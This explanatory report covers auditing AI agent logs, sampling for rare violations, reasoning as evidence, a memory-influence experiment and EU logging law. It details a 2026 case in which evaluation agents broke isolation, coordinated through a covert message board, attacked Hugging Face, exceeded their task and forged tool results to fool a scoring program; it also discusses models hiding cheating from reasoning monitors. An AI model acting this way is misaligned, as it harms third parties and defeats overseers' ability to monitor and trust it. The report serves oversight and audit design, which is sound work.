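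Random samples work well for common behaviour but are nearly useless by themselves for rare behaviour. AISI found that one agent refused 10% of the time, which would show up clearly in a few hundred runs. But a random 1,000 of the company's original 100,000 traces would contain one violation on average, with a 37% chance of containing none.

Dubois and colleagues suggest using a broad scanner first when a behaviour is rare. To find cheating through web searches, for example, a team could flag every run that used the internet and have people read those. They also recommend checking some unflagged runs and hiding the scanner's results from human reviewers, who might otherwise be swayed by them. When the label is a matter of judgement, such as whether a reply was harmful, several people should label each case because they will often disagree.

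A human reviewer with the full trace can usually tell whether the agent made a particular tool call and whether a written rule prohibited it. This is easier in evaluations, where the rules and the intended solution are normally available. In ordinary use, the reviewer may not know about an exception, such as one a manager approved by phone.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and an evaluation log can include it. In one CORE-Bench run, the agent had to report which of several scheduling methods used the most energy and which had the shortest average wait. Its final answer named a method for each in the correct format, but in its reasoning the agent had written that it couldn't run the full simulations and would give the most plausible answers, based on how such methods typically behave. A reviewer could have suspected a guess because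 the log had no simulation results, and could confirm it by reading the reasoning.

Investigators can also use an agent's reasoning to distinguish between explanations that fit the same tool call. If the Northfield agent wrote "the clerk's latest message gives a new address, so I'll use that", the investigator would know to examine the message instead of the address book.

A model's written reasoning may not describe the process that led to its action, because the model generates it in the same way as the rest of its output. The reasoning may leave out something that influenced the model, or give a respectable reason for a choice the model would have made anyway. Training can make this worse, because a model penalised for reasoning that mentions cheating may learn to stop mentioning it and continue to cheat. For this reason, METR counts OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's reasoning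 as a good safety practice.

An admission of a violation in written reasoning is therefore much stronger evidence than the absence of one. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a future model showed far less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because the model might have become harder to catch rather than better behaved. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release can't tell which has happened, because that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitorability, meaning how well a reader can detect misbehaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra.

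Access is another problem. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning for the evaluation, but an auditor without such an arrangement may have only a summary or nothing.

For many purposes, an auditor doesn't need to determine an agent's motive. NIST's definition of cheating isn't limited to violations of explicit rules and doesn't depend on what the model understood, so reviewers can label a run by what happened in it. This is sensible for scoring a test, but a company whose agent made a wrong payment still has to find out the cause if it wants to prevent another.

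### Testing causes by changing one input

A more reliable way to find a cause is to change one thing and run the agent again. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents TRACE, a framework for doing this that is unrelated to the AgenTrust records of the same name. The researcher sets up a standard agent, varies one component, such as its instructions, tools or memory of the user, and runs each version many times. Search tools can return fixed results so every run has the same information available.

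For each run, TRACE records:

- the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions
- the complete text assembled before each call to the model, and the request sent to the provider
- every tool definition and tool call
- which memories the software selected, how it worded them, when it inserted them and whether they changed
- any changes to files in the agent's workspace
- the model name that the researcher requested and the name that the provider reported

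The agent cannot see the program that keeps these records. The record of the assembled text is particularly useful because an auditor can read exactly what the model received instead of inferring it from the answer.

Hagar used TRACE to test whether a short memory about the user changes the sources an agent cites. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, with one of nine memories or none. Each combination ran ten times, for a total of 3,000 runs. In every run of a given question, the search tool returned the same ten articles, one of which contained misinformation or a conspiracy theory.

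Hagar measured political balance using the first three sources cited, subtracting the number of left-leaning sources from the number of right-leaning ones and dividing by the number of sources counted. Scores run from −1 (all left-leaning) to 1 (all right-leaning). Replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one raises the score by 2/3, so a shift of 0.125 equals about one such replacement in every five answers.

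| Memory | What Hagar measured | Average change from no memory |
|---|---|---|
| User likes a named left-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three sources | +33 percentage points |
| User likes a named centrist publisher | Publisher among first three sources | +33 percentage points |
| User likes a named right-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three sources | +39 percentage points |
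| User is a Republican | Political balance | +0.125 |
| User is a Democrat | Political balance | −0.035, possibly chance |
| User distrusts mainstream media | Political balance | +0.123 |
| User distrusts mainstream media | Misinformation article cited anywhere | +6.3 percentage points |
| User keeps a houseplant | All of these measures | No detectable change |

The houseplant result suggests that the content of a memory, rather than the mere addition of a sentence, caused the changes.

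The average for misinformation combines very different results from individual models. Claude Opus 5.5 cited the misleading articles in 54% of answers with the distrust memory, up from 24% without it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cited them slightly less often, and the three OpenAI models never did. Citations count even when the agent criticises the article, so the increase doesn't show that agents endorsed more false claims.

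An auditor with only a log of tool calls would have missed the cause, because the memory was in a message hidden from the user and not in any tool's arguments or results. GPT-6 Astra cited the preferred right-leaning publisher among its first three sources in 24% of answers without the memory and 78% with it. If the memory never discouraged a citation, it made the difference in about 54 of every 78 answers that cited the publisher when the memory was present, and the other 24 would have cited it anyway. Even a full trace of a single answer wouldn't show whether the memory had made the difference.

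Hagar acknowledges that these results may not apply to commercial assistants, which have longer memories and different software from TRACE's, and that five questions on one election are a narrow test. There is strong evidence that a single sentence can change an agent's choices, but the size of the effect could be quite different with other agents or questions.

The company could use the same method to investigate the Northfield invoice. If it saved the full conversation and every tool result, it could rerun the errand 100 times with the clerk's suspicious message and 100 times without it, using a copy of the mail tool that doesn't send anything. If the wrong address appeared only in runs with the message, the message almost certainly caused the mistake. The company would need the same version of the model, which the provider may have replaced since the day of the email.

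## What the records showed after the agent break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack to its agents, even though it had records of most of what they had done. A company that runs an evaluation can save almost everything an agent does, which should help it notice when something goes wrong.

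The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, a research model that the company never intended to release was responsible for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages through an internal store of software packages. About 700 joined the attack.

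### Hugging Face found the attack first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI-assisted detection first revealed the attack. The company cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack publicly on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data.

On 19 July, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity inside its research systems. The investigation led to an account on an outside storage service, where the agents had left Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and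 the same storage account. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July.

The two companies made the connection by comparing their records. Trace identifiers are designed to link such records, but an agent that is breaking into a system has no reason to pass one on. Here a server name, a storage account and some stolen credentials happened to link them instead.

### Delays in four cases

Three other agent incidents of 2026 took longer to become public. One involved the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The others were a series of breaches during Anthropic's evaluations and an incident in a test of Google's Gemini.

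| Incident | Agents acted | Discovery | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 13 July (Hugging Face); 20 July (OpenAI) | 16 July (Hugging Face); 21 July (OpenAI) |
| Australian Medicare portal | June | August | September |
| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | | 30 July |
| Gemini test | May | | September |

The public learned of the Hugging Face attack five days after it began. The delay was at least two months for the Medicare incident, and about three months or more for the Gemini test and the earliest of the Anthropic breaches. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern. The typical delay may be longer, because the table can include only incidents that someone discovered. The dates don't show whether a company lacked the records, had them but didn't read them, or knew and waited to publish.

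### The records on each side

Hugging Face and OpenAI had very different evidence. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's forensic timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs the attacker left on an outside code sandbox. Elastic, a security vendor, reports that Hugging Face analysed the records with its own language models because the safety filters on commercial models blocked the material.

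OpenAI had the agents' traces. It invited METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, to examine them, and three investigators spent six days at its offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe two main sources:

- a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries that began with "zz", the prefix the agents used for messages
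- about 1,300 traces that included the agents' written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long

The first message on the board was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. An agent that had named itself after its task was asking for ideas because the flaw it had been told to exploit seemed to lead nowhere. Most other entries were fragments of files, because agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. After reassembling the pieces, the investigators had about 6,000 files and 63,000 messages. They estimated that unclassified entries contained a few thousand more, bringing the published total to over 70,000.

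Any agent could post under any name, so the investigators then tried to identify who wrote each message by searching the traces for the action that had produced it. In a random sample of 100 messages, they found the exact action for 93 and the likely author of another six. They concluded that the agents in their traces were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. That is slightly stronger than the sample supports by itself, because 99 matches out of 100 are consistent with a true share of about 95%.

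After one agent accidentally impersonated another on 13 July, some agents began to sign their messages. By the end of that day, 19 agents had published public keys and sent 429 signed messages. Signatures could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not which run held that key. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

The traces had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the time, such as by running `date`, and estimated the times of the actions in between. They tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off, in a trace with few clock readings.

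### How the choice of traces changed the findings

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 traces that OpenAI had selected because they contained signs of the intrusion. When the investigators sampled 15 messages about Hugging Face, they could find the author of only three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the selected traces covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

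For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for traces that mentioned the board's location and supplied 1,196 of them. These let the investigators follow the board's large joint projects from start to finish. The traces also revealed that some agents had falsified results in their own traces, which the investigators hadn't known when they submitted their two earlier drafts. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back, but the episode shows how much an outside auditor can miss when the audited company chooses the sample.

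The count of 700 attackers is less certain than the count of messages. It comes from GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the traces and labelled the agents that had attacked Hugging Face or clearly tried to help the attack, for example by looking for exposed credentials. Hugging Face, which had no access to the traces, referred to "the agent" in the singular.

### Two accounts of the motive

Hugging Face concluded from the actions it recovered that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Both conclusions are reasonable inferences from a list of actions.

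Wijk and colleagues, who also had the agents' written reasoning, concluded instead that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the scoring program worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, so stolen solutions were of limited use. But they believed that the scoring program would read their traces and reject an answer obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

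A language model labelled the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
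| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled around 60 of the agents as mainly trying to understand the scoring program, and roughly 30 as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' traces. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels in detail, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. OpenAI's report, published the same day, describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. The investigators' account seems better supported because it explains why agents that already had answers kept searching. But investigators couldn't have chosen between the two explanations from a record of actions alone.

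### What the investigators could not establish

At least 96 of the traces, or about 7%, contain a tool result that didn't come from the command shown next to it. The forgeries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. They found no sign that any agent had forged results on a larger scale, but they couldn't rule it out, since a successful forgery would be hard to spot. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the scoring program rather than people.

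OpenAI reports that none of the observed attempts to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the 96 traces, but OpenAI makes the statement while discussing its models' training, so it may refer to different runs. Either way, the traces given to the investigators did contain false results, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a company's own copy is accurate just because the agent can't edit it afterwards.

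Several other gaps remained:

- Some agents' environments had restarted, which erased recent activity from their traces. The investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.
- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators found no successful deletions or edits but couldn't exclude them.
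- Some agents also communicated through other services. The investigators believe this was a small share of the total.
- A large number of agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, and nobody has explained why.

The investigators also depended on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze material that would have taken people far too long to read. It wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of the analysis agents missed a lot of data, and others tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The same model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had lied to them.

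The investigators couldn't test causes by rerunning the main model with one thing changed, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident. OpenAI also set the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, and excluded its safeguards and its own response from the investigation. It could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to ask whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, which could take weeks or months.

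### What a protocol log would have added

OpenAI's report describes the agents' environment as a computer with a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install packages. It doesn't mention MCP or any other standard tool protocol, so the agents appear to have used general computer access. They posted to the message board by sending ordinary web requests to the package store.

If OpenAI had offered the command line as an MCP tool and logged every call, the log would have contained the text of each command and its result. The traces already contained both, along with the agent's reasoning, so the log would have given the investigators little new to read. It might still have helped in three ways.

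The most certain benefit of a gateway is that it would have recorded the time of every tool call, so the investigators wouldn't have had to estimate times. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 calls but said that doing so for all of them wasn't feasible in the time available.

A log could also have made it easier to tell the agents apart. Until early July, many of them used the same credential for the package store, so an account name in the store's records could refer to any of them. A separate identifier for each run would have distinguished their calls to the command-line tool. But a request that a command then sends to the package store isn't an MCP call, so it carries the identifier only if other software adds it.

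Finally, a gateway's copy might have exposed the falsified results, depending on where they were falsified. If an agent alters a result before it reaches the gateway, the gateway will record the false version. An auditor would then need a record from the machine where the command ran, such as the operating system's list of programs started, and could look for commands in the trace that are missing from that record.

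Narrow tools would have made a bigger difference than logging. If the agents could have reached the package store only through an `install_package` tool that accepted a known package name and version, `zzHELP_PHASEONE` would have been an invalid argument, and the gateway could have refused it and raised an alert. But ExploitGym measures how well a model can attack software, and a model can hardly do that without a command line, so OpenAI could have used a narrow tool for the package store but not for the whole test.

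No log on OpenAI's side, in any format, could have fully shown what happened inside Hugging Face. An investigator needs the victim's records for that.

### Warnings that people read and records that nobody did

The missing times and erased activity made the attack harder to reconstruct, but they weren't why OpenAI was slow to discover it. Its report lists several earlier opportunities:

| Date | What OpenAI had | What followed |
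|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to use the board |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents and their message board | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the test |
| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package store | OpenAI replaced the store, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
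| 8–13 July | Traces in which agents discussed the attack in plain language | OpenAI's monitoring of written reasoning had focused on coding agents, not research runs |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in research systems | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

The traces from 8 to 13 July existed, but nobody read them in time. Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one described another agent's uploads as malicious and decided not to take part. Someone who read a handful of these traces on 11 July would probably have understood what was happening. None of the agents told a person, though the investigators' search found between three and six that considered it.

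The failure in May, June and early July was different. People did read the evidence, and on 27 June they identified the test and the message board, but OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise the significance of the communication between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The responders needed a rule for what to do when agents that should be isolated start communicating, and someone with the authority to stop the test, since a better log wouldn't have corrected the leaders' judgement.

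The training records contained warnings too. After the incident, OpenAI used language models to review millions of earlier runs. In one training run behind the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly flat, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data they weren't supposed to share, had risen sharply. Agents had also probed systems outside the task more often. OpenAI had kept the evidence for both trends but hadn't measured them before the review.

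### Changes to monitoring and response

Most of the changes OpenAI announced in August concern reading records and acting on them. It extended automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions to the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and wants the monitoring to cover every case in which a model has tools. The monitors are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of flagging something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also building a way to stop evaluations automatically when nobody answers an alert.

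A new protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents, and who can decide to stop a run. This addresses the mistake of 27 June more directly than more monitoring does. OpenAI is also adding sensors to its machines and setting a common minimum standard for monitoring accounts and networks across its research systems. The sensors could provide some of the independent evidence an investigator needs to check a suspicious trace.

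For its part, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents were explicit about what they were doing. But OpenAI had already studied the incident closely when it made this claim, and its report doesn't give a false alarm rate. At one serious false alarm per 1,000 runs, a test with 20,000 runs would leave staff with 20 to clear, each within 30 minutes to avoid pausing the work. Staff who had to do this every day might start dismissing alerts too quickly, as the on-call team did in June.

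## Legal duties and technical standards for agent logs

The monitoring that OpenAI announced after the break-ins is company policy, and OpenAI can change it. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will make some record-keeping a legal duty, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The duties fall on the provider, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses the system in its work.

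### Articles 12, 19 and 26

Article 12 is about what a system must be able to record. According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. These must include events relevant to:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or changes that amount to a substantial modification
- the provider's monitoring of the system once it is on the market
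- the deployer's monitoring of the system in use

The article lists required fields only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. Those systems must be able to record the start and end of each use, the database they searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. For every other high-risk system, companies have to work out which events are relevant.

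Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can override them.

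These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment postponed them. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The logging articles now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include employment, education and credit assessment. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

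### Agents outside these duties

The logging articles probably wouldn't apply to most of the agents discussed so far, because tasks like sending Northfield an invoice or buying a pair of trainers aren't among the high-risk uses above.

The AI Act, as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes and those developed solely for scientific research. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no deployer duties. Open-source systems are mostly exempt unless they are high-risk.

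The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The logging articles therefore probably wouldn't have covered OpenAI's ExploitGym runs, even if the models had been meant for a high-risk use.

Modulos, a compliance software vendor, reports that high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates are also exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. A vendor that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging duties for some time. Agents change often, so the length of the exemption will depend largely on whether a new model or an extra tool counts as a significant change.

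### Standards still in draft

Two technical standards nearing completion could supply the detail that Article 12 lacks. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard on AI system logging, and prEN 18229-1 is the logging part of a European framework for trustworthy AI. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the first was a final draft and the second was awaiting approval. Zhao's team could not read either text, and it remains unclear what fields they specify or whether either defines a format for an agent's session.

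Other bodies have published more guidance, though none of it creates a legal duty. OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists the ten main risks for agents. In entry ASI02, it asks companies to log the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as an email's recipient. Zhao cites another entry, ASI03, when discussing approvals, and argues that the evidence of an approval should be a permission covering the particular action and its arguments.

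An IETF draft similarly states that confirmations in an agent's own interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization". It also requires tamper-evident audit records, but the seven fields it sets as a minimum do not include the arguments that OWASP asks companies to log.

NIST is at an earlier stage. Its July 2026 draft on AI documentation, AI 300-1, covers datasets and models but leaves whole systems to future work, so it has no fields for approval steps or for rules about which tools an agent may use. A second draft, AI 200-2, covers evaluation. NIST and CAISI also launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in 2026, according to the Singapore Consensus's companion report on agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

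Companies have started to propose their own formats. In *Agentic process evidence*, Kainan and Hershman (2026) of JFrog, which sells software for managing code releases, argue that no widely adopted standard yet covers the origin and governance of agents' work. Their session log must include an identifier, the name and version of the program running the agent, and a timeline of events with exact times. The model's name is optional. A separate signed statement must name an accountable person but need not name a human reviewer. The paper doesn't report any use of the design.

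### A hiring agent with four tools

Suppose an employer in the EU buys an agent to screen applicants for an accounting job. The vendor launched it in 2028 and runs it on its own servers. The agent has four tools:

| Tool | What it does | Who runs the server |
|---|---|---|
| `read_application` | Fetches a CV and the applicant's answers | Employer |
| `check_certificate` | Checks whether a qualification is genuine | Outside company |
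| `save_score` | Stores a score out of 100 | Vendor |
| `send_decision` | Emails an invitation or a rejection | Employer |

The agent gives a job applicant 41 points, a recruiter clicks "approve", and the agent rejects the applicant. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers employment, so the system is almost certainly high-risk, with the vendor as its provider and the employer as its deployer. The employer must also tell applicants that it uses such a system.

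To satisfy Article 12, the companies would probably need to log each tool call with its time, arguments and result, as well as the versions of the model and instructions, any errors, and the recruiter's decision. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, explains how a log of the system's inputs and outputs serves all three purposes. Such a log can help the vendor find job applications that caused unwanted behaviour and detect a gradual change in scores, and it lets the employer monitor the system's operation.

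*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are insufficient when people and AI share the work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. That is a good reason to record what the recruiter saw and how long she spent on it. It is less clear whether Article 12 requires these records, since it doesn't mention such details and regulators haven't started to enforce it.

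Even a good log would leave several of the five questions partly unanswered:

| Question | What the log would show | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent call? | The four tools and their arguments | Anything it did by another route |
| On whose authority? | The recruiter's account approved the rejection | Whether she read the application |
| With what effect? | The mail server accepted the email | Whether the certificate check was correct |
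| Is the record complete and unaltered? | Nothing reliable by itself | Whether someone removed or edited an entry |
| Why did the agent do it? | The CV, the score and any written reasoning | Whether her name or a career break lowered the score |

The last question probably matters most to the applicant. The vendor could investigate it by running her application many times with a different name, but only if the vendor still had the application and the same model.

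The records could also be hard to find. The employer controls the application and the email, while the vendor has the score and the model's output. Neither controls the outside company's log of the certificate check, so neither has to keep it. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, warns that a system often outlasts the contract with the supplier that logs it. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, mid-sized companies usually have retention policies but often can't prove that these cover a particular AI system.

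If the agent rejected her on 14 January 2029, an employer that kept logs for only six months could delete them in mid-July, but she might not complain until September. The employer should arguably keep hiring records for longer, because the period has to suit the system's purpose, but the Act doesn't specify how much longer.

### How the Singapore Consensus divides the work

Bengio and colleagues define auditability as the principle that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. They assign more detailed responsibilities than the AI Act does:

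| Party | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Agent developer | Record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including rejected plans, and give users a way to inspect what the agent did |
| Deployer | Adapt logging to the agent's use, protect logs against tampering, and set up monitoring and alerts |
| Operator of the orchestration layer | Keep records coherent when several agents or organisations take part |

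The orchestration layer is the software that divides a job among agents. If the hiring agent passed certificate checks to another company's agent, the vendor would probably operate this layer and would be responsible for making sure that the two logs could be joined. This responsibility isn't binding, but it covers a role that the AI Act's list of operators omits.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) points out that Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logging but not tamper-evidence. The companion report therefore overstates what EU law requires when it claims that regulators are converging on logs that are automatic, tamper-evident and detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's decisions.

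### Who may audit, and with what access

Under the AI Act, either the provider or a notified body (an outside organisation that a government has approved) assesses whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. Deployers must cooperate with the authorities. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but Ghanem and Al-Bander note that the city's definition of an independent auditor covers only the auditor's relationship with the company.

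One proposal treats an auditor's independence as a matter of degree, determined by the auditor's software and evidence as well as by who controls it. The proposal gives an audit three grades, each from 0 to 3. The principal grade (*P*) depends on who controls the auditor, the substrate grade (*S*) on which AI components the auditor shares with the agent, and the evidence grade (*E*) on who could have altered the records.

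| Grade | Principal | Substrate | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | Same model, instructions, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | Logs the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records with an outside witness |
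| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI components, and a separate route to the data | Records from attested hardware |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three, min(*P*, *S*, *E*), because a single weakness can spoil an audit. An honest, independent auditor will still reach the wrong conclusion if the records are forged. Full access to the system doesn't solve this problem, because the provider may have altered the records the auditor sees.

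The substrate grade matters when AI systems do the checking, because similar models tend to miss the same faults. If *n* reviewers' mistakes have a correlation of *ρ*, they are worth this many independent reviewers:

```
n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)
```

With nine reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of independent reviewers is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8. Adding more reviewers at that correlation cannot raise this number above 2. An employer that ran five copies of the hiring agent's own model to check its scores would therefore gain little from the last four.

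The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a hard case for this scheme. The investigators came from separate organisations but had no enforceable right of access, so their principal grade would be 2 at most. OpenAI controlled the traces, which makes the evidence grade 1. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack and did much of the work of reading the traces, so findings that depended on its labels alone would get 0 for substrate. The overall grade would then be 0, the same as if OpenAI had simply asked its agents what happened, although the investigators learned far more than those answers would have shown. For this reason, Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend publishing all three grades.

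Nobody has tested whether higher grades lead to better audits. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an internal team using the provider's logs and a second model from the agent's own family could detect only two of four fault types, and would find and report 5.9% of the faults of those two types that the agent missed. This assumes that the second model catches 9.9% of those faults and that the team reports 60% of the faults caught. Other plausible values give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The only outside application they report is a company's grading of its own verification systems, which they treat as an example and not as a test.

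### Turning a claim into something an auditor can check

Zhao starts from the claims that companies make about their agents. Suppose the employer says that "a person reviews every rejection". Under Zhao's definition, an auditor can check this only after the parties have fixed four things:

- the policy and its version, such as version 3 of the hiring policy, which requires a recruiter to approve each named rejection before the agent sends it
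- the actions and period, such as every rejection sent in January
- the records and who writes them, such as the vendor's agent log, the employer's approval log and the mail gateway's delivery log
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim that every rejection had approval is contradicted if the gateway delivered even one rejection that has no approval in a complete approval log. The claim is supported only if independent records cover every rejection and show that each one had approval. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor names the missing record.

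An agent's own log can't support the claim by itself, even if it is signed, because the agent could have sent an unapproved rejection without recording it.

Zhao cites an experiment in which other researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log kept by the agent's own software. A hash chain over that log exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28. For the hiring agent, the mail gateway could keep the outside log, as long as every rejection had to pass through it.

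Zhao's example uses invented records of a firm whose agent emails documents. One email has a confirmation from the agent's chat window but no matching permission in the authorisation server's complete log, so the email contradicts the firm's claim of human approval. The server's log for another email has been lost, so the verdict is undecidable. That seems right, since a missing log isn't evidence that nobody gave permission. But a company could benefit from losing its records unless the auditor reported the loss separately, as Zhao recommends.

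The method hasn't been tested. Zhao proposes testing it by planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some of the records, and counting how often auditors reach the right verdict. A correct verdict would show that a recruiter approved a rejection, but not that she understood the application.

### Full logs and data protection

A full log of the hiring agent would contain thousands of CVs, with home addresses, employment histories and perhaps details of illnesses. The AI Act doesn't override the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which requires companies to limit the personal data they collect and to keep it no longer than they need it. Companies therefore have to justify what they log and how long they keep it.

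Security is another reason to log less. Bengio and colleagues warn that logs can become targets for attackers because they contain sensitive inputs and tool parameters. Tamper-evident records, which nobody can alter without detection, can also make the privacy problem worse because they are harder to correct or delete. Ghanem and Al-Bander suggest using tamper-evidence only for the records on which an audit's conclusion depends. Zhao would limit the independent record to the fields that the auditor's rule needs.

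Redaction can achieve much of this. The log could refer to "applicant 5127" and keep her name in a separate file that few people can open. An auditor could still check that a recruiter approved applicant 5127's rejection before the agent sent it. The log could also replace her email address with a hash of the address and a secret random value, so the auditor could check that the email went to the approved recipient. If the hash didn't include the secret value, anyone could hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match.

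Redacted logs work well for checking approvals but poorly for explaining decisions. If a log no longer contains an applicant's name or CV, nobody can test whether either affected the applicant's score. Keeping complete records for a random sample of applicants would help the vendor look for bias across the whole group. But with a 5% sample, any given applicant would have a 95% chance of being left out.

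Another partial answer is to keep some details longer than others. The companies could store the full trace for six months, then keep only the tool names, times, versions, score and approval. They could suspend the deletion for any applicant who complained, but that would help only those who complained before the six months ended.
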